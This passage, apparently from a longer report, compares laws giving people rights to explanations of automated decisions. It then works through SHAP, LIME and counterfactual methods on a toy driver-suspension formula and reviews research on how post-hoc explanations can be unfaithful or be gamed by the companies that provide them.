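| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by most types of high-risk AI system, including those for credit and managing workers | A decision based on the system's output that has legal or similar effects and that the person considers harmful | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | National market surveillance authorities |
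| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applicants for credit | A refusal or other adverse action, whoever or whatever decided | The specific principal reasons | Federal regulators, and applicants through lawsuits |
| UK GDPR, as amended in 2025 | Anyone in the UK whose personal data an organisation uses for the decision | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and how to contest it | The data protection regulator and courts |
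| California's privacy regulations | Residents, including workers and contractors, who deal with larger businesses | Technology that replaces human judgement about finance, housing, education, work or health care | A notice before use and, on request, the purpose, logic and outcome | The state privacy agency and attorney general |

The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, avoids the problem of human involvement left by the SCHUFA judgment. A lender's duty applies whenever automated processing plays a part in the assessment, even if an employee approves the result. The consumer can also express a view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. For credit, these rules cover every step of the chain except a guarantee that the review will correct the mistake.

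Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a human makes the final decision, if that decision is based on the output of a high-risk system. The deployer must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which seems less demanding than explaining the procedure "actually applied". This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. It is safer to assume that they cannot do so before December 2027, the date to which the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems of this kind. The right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and it can hardly operate without the classification rules, which are in the chapter on high-risk systems. Someone could still argue that the right already exists, because Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act.

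The Act's definition of AI may also matter to the driver, because it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people. If an analyst picked the weights in the suspension formula, it may fall outside the Act, while the version that adjusts its own weights every night would probably fall within it. The distinction doesn't matter under the GDPR, because Article 22 covers any automated processing of personal data.

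American law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an unsuccessful applicant. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and it suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

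In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that using complex algorithms does not exempt lenders from the duty to give specific reasons, even if they cannot explain the results themselves. In 2025 the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents as part of a general retreat from regulation. But such guidance only interprets the law, and the duty remains in the Act and in Regulation B, so a lender that cannot identify its reasons would still have trouble complying.

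A short list of reasons is easy to read, but it can leave out how the reasons work together. If a lender used the driver formula to decide on loans, a notice listing only "detour flag" and "new account" would not show how the two interact. The omission would not harm someone who wants to correct a false flag, but it would matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to wait a year before reapplying.

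The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now lets organisations in the United Kingdom base automated decisions on their legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Organisations must still tell people about the decisions and let them contest the results before a human. Mills & Reeve do not think Uber's process would necessarily have been lawful in the UK. British courts can also depart from the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, so the UK could come to require a different depth of explanation from the EU.

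California's rules on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions to suspend a worker, including an independent contractor. People can ask for enough information about the logic to understand how the technology processed their data, and in many cases they can opt out. For some decisions, a business can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. As in Europe, the rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers other evidence and has authority to change the decision. Unlike the CJEU's judgment, the rules let a business leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a court or regulator.

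The EU's Platform Work Directive is more specific than any of these laws and may soon matter more to drivers in Europe. It covers people who work through apps, whether or not they are employees, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, name a contact person who can discuss them, and answer a request for review within two weeks. The driver would receive the reasons without having to ask for them or know that an algorithm was involved.

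## How explanations of a decision are computed

Few programs are as easy to read as the driver model, so most explanation methods change a program's inputs, run it again and observe how the output changes. Three of these methods have become standard. Shapley values divide the score among the inputs, LIME fits a simpler formula to the program, and counterfactual explanations name a change that would have reversed the decision. The driver model's formula is known, so we can use it to check each method's results.

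The driver with all three marks scores 90, and a driver with none scores 10. Of the 80-point difference, 30 points come from the detour flag, 10 from the low rating, and 40 from the combination of the flag and the new account.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

The simplest feature attribution method removes one input at a time and records how far the score falls. Without the flag, she would score 20, a fall of 70. With an older account, she would score 50, a fall of 40, and without the low rating, she would score 80, a fall of 10. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 120 when there are only 80 points to attribute. The method counts the 40 interaction points twice because removing either the flag or the new account eliminates them.

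The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a problem of the same form in 1953. Several players earn a sum together and want to divide it fairly, but what each contributes depends on who else is there. Shapley imagined the players arriving one by one and credited each with the increase in the sum on arrival, averaged over every possible order. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied the idea to individual predictions, with the inputs as players, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recounts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this and several other methods into one framework called SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations".

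Suppose that an input which has not yet arrived counts as 0. The starting point, or baseline, is then a driver with no marks, who scores 10. Three marks can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Detour flag | New account | Low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, account, rating | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Flag, rating, account | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Rating, flag, account | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Account, flag, rating | 70 | 0 | 10 |
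| Account, rating, flag | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| Rating, account, flag | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **10** |

The averages add up to 80. The flag's average is its own 30 points plus half of the 40 interaction points, and the other half goes to the new account.

The general formula groups together the orders in which the same inputs arrive before input i. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

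φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. An exclamation mark after a whole number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to that number, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. For the flag, the four possible groups give 1/3 × 30 + 1/6 × 30 + 1/6 × 70 + 1/3 × 70 = 50.

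The case for this division rests on a proof. Lundberg and Lee consider attributions that assign each input a number and add the numbers up, and they require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the baseline and the credits add up to the score.
- Missingness: an absent input gets no credit.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall.

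Only Shapley values have all three. Removing one input at a time violates local accuracy, since 10 + 120 is 130 rather than 90.

Lundberg and Lee also tested SHAP on people. In one task, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone, but only 2 with both. Online workers divided the 2 points between the symptoms. Across this task and a second one, their answers agreed with SHAP much better than with competing methods. This is evidence that people find SHAP's division plausible, but it does not show that they learn from it how the score works.

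A driver who reads "new account: 20" will probably conclude that a new account always contributes 20 points, when it contributes either 0 or 40, depending on the flag. Extensions of the method that Sarpong and Commey describe also assign points to pairs of inputs. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, would give 30 for the flag, 10 for the rating, 0 for the new account and 40 for the flag and new account together, which matches the original formula. Including pairs makes the list longer, since ten inputs make 45 pairs.

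The figures explain her score, but she is complaining about the suspension. An analyst can apply the same method to the suspension decision, counting a suspension as 1 and anything else as 0. With the threshold at 60, the formula suspends exactly those drivers who have both a flag and a new account, so the flag and the new account each get a credit of 1/2 and the low rating gets 0. A letter that listed reasons by their share of the score would include the low rating, which made no difference to the outcome.

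Calculating Shapley values exactly soon requires a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Three inputs have eight combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations, although a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

### The choice of a baseline

The all-zeros baseline suits the driver model because a zero means that a driver lacks the mark. It would suit a loan model less well, since hardly any applicant has an income of zero. Even for drivers, the company could choose another baseline, such as a driver whose account is new like hers but who has no other marks. That driver also scores 10, so there are still 80 points to share, but the flag now gets 70, the rating 10 and the new account nothing. The company could then truthfully send her an attribution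 that gives the age of her account no weight, because it had compared her with another driver whose account was new.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single fixed comparison Baseline Shapley. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, instead treats an absent input as unknown, so v(S) is the average score of drivers who match her on the inputs in S. Suppose that one driver in ten has a flag, one in five has a low rating, half have new accounts, and the three are unrelated. The average score is then 17. Her score is 73 points higher, with 54 of those points credited to the flag, 11 to the new account and 8 to the rating. The new account gets less credit than before because new accounts are common.

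Related inputs pose a harder problem. Suppose the company also records each driver's district, which the formula ignores, and most flags come from one district. Learning that a driver works there raises her expected score, so the district receives some of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi object that an auditor looking for discrimination could wrongly conclude that the model uses an input it ignores. The usual alternative fills in the absent inputs independently of one another. The district then gets no credit, but the method may have to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man in a medical model, and its output for them may mean little.

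Researchers disagree about which version to prefer, and Sarpong and Commey summarise both sides. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent substitution in almost all cases because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues, writing about risk management, prefer averages that preserve the relations in the data. For a driver who wants to know how the company's formula used her file, independent substitution seems better, because it gives no credit to inputs the formula doesn't use. An analyst who wants to know what can be inferred about likely fraud from a district might reasonably choose the other version.

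Lundberg and Lee's proof shows that the division is unique once somebody has decided what the absence of an input means. The two camps disagree about that decision, so the proof does not resolve their dispute.

### Fitting a simpler formula

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates a complicated program with a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any program that classifies things. In its usual form it has five steps:

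1. Describe the case by features a person can understand, such as which words a message contains.
2. Create many variants of the case by switching some of these features off.
3. Run the original program on every variant and record its outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original case.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few terms to the recorded outputs, and present its coefficients as the explanation.

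In symbols, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f(z) is the program's output for variant z, g(z) is the simple formula's output, π(z) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The first part measures how badly the simple formula imitates the program near the case in question.

The idea is easiest to follow without the weights for closeness. There are only eight combinations of the driver's inputs, so an analyst can use all of them equally. The linear formula with the smallest total squared error is then

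Stand-in score = 50D + 10R + 20N

A linear formula cannot include the interaction term 40·D·N. The fit replaces it with 20 points for the flag, 20 for the new account and a deduction of 10, which cancels the original starting score. The table compares the fitted scores with the true scores. Its last column gives a second fit, which divides a combination's weight by three for each mark that the driver has and the combination lacks.

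| D | R | N | True score | Stand-in, equal weights | Stand-in, nearer cases count more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −12.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 17.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 47.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 60 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 80 | 70 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 80 | 87.5 |

The equally weighted stand-in gets every score wrong by 10 points but reaches the right decision for seven of the eight combinations. It reaches the wrong one for a driver with a flag, a low rating and an old account. She scores 50 and keeps working under the real rule, but scores 60 and loses her work under the stand-in. Someone who compared decisions only for other kinds of driver would find no errors.

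The second fit is closer to how LIME works. Its formula, −12.5 + 60D + 10R + 30N, is off by only 2.5 points for the driver with all three marks and happens to get all eight decisions right. But it gives a driver with no marks a score of −12.5, which is impossible under the real formula. That is acceptable in a local explanation, which is meant to be accurate only for similar cases, as long as the reader knows this. Real LIME draws a random sample of variants, because a text of 50 different words has too many combinations to try them all. Two runs on the same case can therefore give different explanations.

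How quickly the weights fall is another choice. If they fall very steeply, the coefficients approach 70 for the flag, 40 for the new account and 10 for the rating, the same figures as removing one input at a time. If they don't fall at all, the coefficients are 50, 20 and 10, the same as the Shapley values. This match depends on the driver formula having no interaction among more than two inputs. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this kind of fit return Shapley values for any model, and Kernel SHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, uses them.

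LIME can help a developer find faults that a program's accuracy on test data doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. Its explanation of the decision on one post showed that the program was relying on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would therefore do badly on texts from elsewhere, despite its high accuracy on the test data.

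Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a program is highly non-linear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggest measuring how well the simple formula fits the variants and showing the user the result. A company that sent the driver three coefficients would need to include this measurement so that she could tell how good the approximation was.

The new account has now received credits of 0, 11, 20, 30 and 40 points for the same driver under the same formula, all calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey argue that every feature attribution depends on choices like those behind these figures, and they propose that anyone who publishes an attribution should state the choices made. In a letter to a suspended driver, the most important choice to state would be whom the company compared her with.

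### Finding a change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "you would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this method to give people explanations they could act on without learning how the program works. Companies have a reason to like the idea, because one such explanation reveals very little of a secret formula.

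The computer searches for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x but produces a chosen output y′. It looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises missing the target, and d measures the distance between the altered case and the real one. The search starts with a small λ and increases it until the output is close enough to the target. It adjusts the data and keeps the program's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training a neural network.

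The results depend on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score, using data known to produce a bias against Black students. They then searched for changes to each student's data that would have led to an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, the search produced impossible grades, including a negative one, and fractional values for race. To fix this, they required race to be one of the two recorded values and divided each change by how much that input typically varies, so that a point on the test no longer counted the same as a point on the grade scale. These changes made the answers short and readable. For example, one Black student would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 on the test instead of 28.

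That answer is evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can leave race unchanged even when race affected the decision, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

Either an older account (a score of 50) or no detour flag (a score of 20) would have been enough to prevent the driver's suspension. Each change alters one input, so a measure that counts changed inputs gives them the same distance, and choosing between them requires another criterion.

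The target score in the search formula can change which explanation the driver gets without anyone noticing. If the company sets the target at 59, just below the threshold, the older account misses it by 9 points and the missing flag by 39, so the search returns the older account. If the company sets the target at 20, the search returns the missing flag. An engineer might choose either number without considering how it affects the driver.

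Both counterfactuals are true, but only the one about the flag involves a fact she could dispute. A company that doesn't want her to object can cite just the age of her account without lying.

Wachter and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. They warn that a single counterfactual may rest on data that are correct and that the person cannot change, so they recommend giving several different ones. They also want people to use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. The ride-hailing company could easily follow this advice, because only two single changes would change its decision. A bank with hundreds of inputs may have to choose a few counterfactuals from thousands. For people who want to contest a decision, a sensible rule would be to include every input that came from somebody else's report, such as the detour flag, since the person affected is often the only one who knows that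 it is wrong. The CJEU suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, but it didn't specify who picks the data.

### Rating the methods against the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle people to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but it does not specify a method for producing them. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates ten common methods against Article 86 and the Act's rules on technical documentation, instructions for users and human oversight, to see which come closest to meeting them.

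The criteria for evaluating explanations fall into three groups. Faithfulness covers whether an explanation includes only inputs that influenced the output, whether it includes all of them, and whether it covers the model's full reasoning. Robustness covers whether similar cases get similar explanations and whether someone could manipulate them. Complexity covers how short an explanation is and how much detail it contains. A legal expert who co-wrote the paper decided which criteria each provision requires. The criteria for Article 86 exclude full reasoning and detail, and resistance to manipulation gets half weight.

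Each method received between 1 and 5 points per criterion. The overall score is the average of the three groups, with 1 as the maximum. Their points and formula give these results for Article 86:

| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the output for each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
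| RuleSHAP | A set of rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple local formula | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also came first for the other provisions. Sovrano and colleagues list RuleSHAP third for Article 86, although DiCE and another method, CEM, tie with it. LIME's score of 0.40 is worse than it looks, because the lowest possible score is 0.20.

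The ranking is less precise than its decimals suggest. ChatGPT drafted the initial points, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They describe the points as meaningful only for comparing these ten methods, and say the overall scores do not prove legal compliance. The ranking did not change when they made small changes to the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the points, which are more subjective. If DiCE had received 2 points instead of 1 for giving similar explanations in similar cases, it would have scored 0.71 and overtaken Anchors. It lost points there because its random search can return different counterfactuals each time. This problem disappears when a model is small enough that all its counterfactuals can be listed.

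SHAP's full marks for faithfulness are also questionable. They apply to exact values, which are rarely practical to compute for large models, and they depend on what counts as the output. SHAP attributes 10 points of the driver's score to her low rating, which is correct in an explanation of the score. But Article 86 concerns the decision, which the rating did not affect. An Anchors rule for her case would probably be "a detour flag and a new account lead to suspension", which is exactly how the formula decides at a threshold of 60.

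The criteria don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone challenge a decision, although Sovrano and colleagues mention contestation as a purpose of Article 86. "Without the detour flag" and "with an older account" are equally true and short, so the ratings don't favour the one that would alert the driver to the closed road.

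## Where post-hoc explanations depart from what the system computed

Anyone can check an explanation of the driver model against its formula, but nobody can do that with a large neural network, so a wrong explanation of one can easily go unnoticed. Some explanation methods give nearly the same output even when the program they are supposed to explain changes. Others respond to such changes but contradict each other, or produce correct figures that readers use to answer a question the figures cannot settle. A company may also prefer a misleading explanation. Most of the experiments that established these problems date from 2018 to 2022, but several tested SHAP and LIME, which are still standard.

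### Pictures that ignore the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Other kinds alter the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Researchers had often judged methods by whether their maps looked right, such as when a map highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird.

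In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks, which hold everything the networks have learned, with random numbers. They started with the layers nearest the output and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal. The plain gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM did change. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, and from its combination with GradCAM stayed nearly the same even when every weight was random.

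A second experiment used networks trained on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. Training continued until the networks had memorised more than 95% of these labels. They had learned nothing about what a 3 looks like and did no better than chance on new pictures, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

A program that writes letters explaining suspensions to drivers could have the same defect. Suppose it always lists the most serious-sounding mark on a driver's file first. If someone scrambled the formula so that a low rating added 70 points and a detour flag added none, the letters would still list the flag first because it sounds more serious. Under the original formula, the letters would look right, and for many drivers they would be right, but only by coincidence.

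Adebayo and colleagues trace the problem partly to edges. An edge detector is a simple image filter that marks sharp transitions without using a trained network, yet its output looks much like some saliency maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird assumes that the network recognised the bird. Two other methods roughly multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Their maps still showed the bird after several stages of randomisation, but the signs, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the originals. These methods therefore seem to fail the test if researchers compare only the strength of the highlighting, and to pass if they also compare the signs.

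Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all the methods that leave the gradient unaltered give different maps when the weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the pictures. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. Its explanations therefore sometimes depend on the model, but users cannot tell when they do unless they already know what the network relies on.

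Researchers now also use the test on networks designed to be easier to interpret. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier built to show which patches of a picture it used. Its maps changed substantially when the weights were random, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That inference is slightly too strong, because maps that depend on the weights could still misreport which patches the classifier used.

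### Methods that contradict each other

Even after a developer discards the methods that ignore the model, the remaining ones often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They were concerned when the methods ranked different inputs as the most important, put them in a different order or differed on whether an input counted for or against the person. Differences in the numbers alone did not concern them, since the methods use different scales.

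Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of the k most important inputs that two explanations have in common. For example, the driver with all three marks has two Shapley attributions. When she is compared with a driver who has no marks, her top two inputs are the flag (50 points) and the new account (20). When she is compared with a driver who has only a new account, they are the flag (70) and the low rating (10). Only the flag is in both pairs, so with k = 2 the feature agreement is 1/2.

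They then applied six methods to programs trained on four datasets. On a dataset of criminal defendants with seven inputs each, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. They ran each method until its answers were stable and, for the defendants, calculated the Shapley values exactly, so sampling error was not the main cause of the disagreement. Agreement was both highest and lowest on photographs. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two gradient methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

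Two explanations can conflict and both be correct. On the defendants, the plain gradient usually agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of a case. A method that multiplies the gradient by the input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the case. The first pair disagreed with the second because they measure different things. If an applicant has no debts, the gradient can be large, since a new debt would hurt her a lot, while the gradient multiplied by her debts is zero. Both numbers are correct, but somebody has to choose which one to report to her.

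Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same defendant to see how they chose between them. When participants thought two explanations conflicted, they relied on SHAP in 66.7% of the cases that included it, and on the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, without mentioning the explanation on the screen. In another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones and tends to screen out the surprising behaviour that a developer most needs to find.

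Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 participants who had met conflicting explanations in their own work (86%) described an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving the conflict. The other two tried to measure faithfulness. The sample is too small to give a reliable percentage, but the interviews support the same conclusion.

One response is to train programs so that different explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This could spare developers some confusion, but explanations that agree may still not be faithful to what the program computed. For example, LIME with equal weights and SHAP both give the driver 50, 20 and 10 points, and neither shows that a new account counts only when there is also a flag.

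### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Readers usually want to know what would happen if something changed. A driver may ask whether her score will fall as her account gets older, and an auditor may ask whether the score responds to a driver's district at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The proof has three conditions:

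- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the credits add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, which is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Linear means that if a program simply adds up separate contributions, each input's credit depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.
- The program could be any member of a fairly flexible family, such as ordinary neural networks.
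- The input can take many values, and the baseline includes some that lie outside the range the reader is asking about.

Suppose that a reader uses only the attribution to judge whether the score rises or falls as an input increases. Call her chance of recognising a falling score the sensitivity, and her chance of recognising a rising one the specificity, each measured on the program where she does worst. Then

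sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin.

A variation on the driver model shows why. Suppose the company records the age of each account in months instead of marking it as new, and compares two drivers who are identical except that one has a 6-month-old account and the other a 24-month-old account. Under one program, the points for age fall steadily from 40 at 6 months to 0 at 24. Under another, they rise from 40 at 6 months to 60 at 12, then fall to 0 at 24. Both programs give the driver with the newer account 40 more points than the other driver, so any complete and linear method credits her account's age with 40 points in both cases. But if she waits three months, her score falls under the first program and rises under the second.

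A credit of zero can mislead in the same way. When the company compares the driver with someone whose account is also new, her new account gets no credit, even though she would have kept working if her account had been older. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values do not establish it.

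The theorem shows that the methods offer no guarantee in the worst case, but they might still usually work on the programs people train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They then changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range to see how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. On tables, LIME and the plain gradient sometimes did much better, because they describe the program's behaviour near the case and do not depend on a distant baseline. On images, every method was close to guessing.

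The theorem does not cover every case. If the program is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If the reader asks only about a tiny change, the gradient gives the answer. She can also run the program repeatedly with different inputs instead of using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for programs whose output never changes faster than their input. By this formula, five runs give a 92% chance of discovering that a 5% change in one input can move the output by more than 1%. For ten inputs at once, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs. A company can easily run a scoring program that many times, but a driver who receives a single letter cannot run it at all. The original driver model has only eight combinations of inputs, so trying them all answers every question of this kind.

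### Explanations from a party with something to hide

Developers looking for faults in their own program want the explanation to be true. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, contrast this case with that of a bank that has refused a loan. The bank knows the customer may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give one she cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues call such a situation adversarial, and a suspended driver is in one too.

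In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest provider could make a discriminatory program's explanations look innocent. They used data on 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. For each dataset they built a program that decided purely by race or, for the loan applicants, by gender. They report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not identify race or gender as important in any test case.

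The decisions themselves were harder to disguise. The program gave every African American defendant one prediction and every other defendant the opposite one, so anyone who compared the results by race would have noticed at once. Real discrimination is seldom so complete, which makes such a comparison harder to interpret. But the comparison would still be based on how the program treated people, which its owner can change only by changing the decisions.

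Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, surveyed more than 300 publications and treat this kind of deception as a risk of all post-hoc explanations. Their main concern is programs that approve people from two groups equally often but judge them by different standards, for example by penalising one group more heavily for debt. They argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a program doesn't do this. Finding unfairness is easier than certifying fairness, though. An explanation that reveals the use of race is still useful evidence to investigate, but one that doesn't mention race shouldn't reassure anyone that the program is fair.

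Bordt and colleagues think that a provider rarely needs to cheat to influence an explanation, because it chooses the method and its settings, trains the program, and often selects the people with whom the method compares the customer. They applied four methods to one program's prediction about one person, described by 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first input, while another method gave the most to the ninth. They conclude that a complicated program generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can accuse the provider of having hidden it.

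This is persuasive about rankings of inputs, but it doesn't show that all explanations are equally good. No method could justify telling the driver that her low rating caused the suspension, because the formula would have suspended her without it. Legislators could also limit the provider's freedom by prescribing the method and the comparison group. But the provider would still train the program, and Bordt and colleagues point out that the exact shape of the boundary between acceptance and refusal also affects the explanations.

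They add that a single explanation gives the provider little reason to be honest. People come to trust an expert over years of good advice, and the expert doesn't want to lose that trust, whereas a customer refused a loan may never deal with the bank again. A ride-hailing company has more reason to be honest because it sends similar letters to many drivers. If the drivers or their union compared the letters, they could notice contradictions that no driver would find alone.

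### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A company that claims its explanations are faithful should be able to show that they are. One common test removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them. If the ranking is right, the system's score should fall quickly.

In the driver model, removing the detour flag lowers the driver's score from 90 to 20. If an explanation ranks the new account second, removing that next leaves the score at 20, because the new account raised the score only in combination with the flag. If another explanation ranks the low rating second, removing that instead lowers the score to 10. The test therefore rates the second explanation higher, even though the low rating made no difference to her suspension and an older account would have prevented it.

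Removing inputs also creates cases unlike any in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in the middle. The output may then change because the picture is unusual, not because the missing part was important. Sara Hooker and colleagues suggested retraining the program without the inputs in question. Krishna and colleagues object that people who use post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying program and so cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a different program. If most detour flags come from one district, a program retrained without the flag could use the district instead and predict almost as well. The test would then suggest that the flag hardly mattered, even if the original program relied on it.

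Researchers can also create data in which they know what determines the label, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks* did with its two-object pictures, and check whether the explanation identifies it. The test is convincing when an explanation highlights the wrong object, since a program that gets the labels right must be using the other one. It shows less when the explanation is right, because real data are messier and what determines the label is usually unknown.

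Even a known formula may not settle which attribution is correct. Every term in the driver model is public, yet different methods credit the driver's new account with anything from 0 to 40 points. A benchmark's designers have to choose one of these values as the truth before they can mark the others wrong. By contrast, anyone with access to the program can test a statement about a definite change, such as "with an older account you would have kept working", by making the change and running the program.

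### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should replace opaque programs and their post-hoc explanations with interpretable models where the stakes are high. An interpretable model is one that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, a points system or the driver formula. Its explanation cannot depart from the computation because the two are the same. Bordt and colleagues argue that if society is unwilling to give the company any discretion, it has to forbid opaque programs for the purpose and favour readable or otherwise constrained ones.

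The usual objection to readable models is that they make more mistakes. Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same tables and reported how often each was right on new cases, though they did not set out to test this objection. The readable one is logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability.

| Model | Defendants | Loan applicants |
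|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

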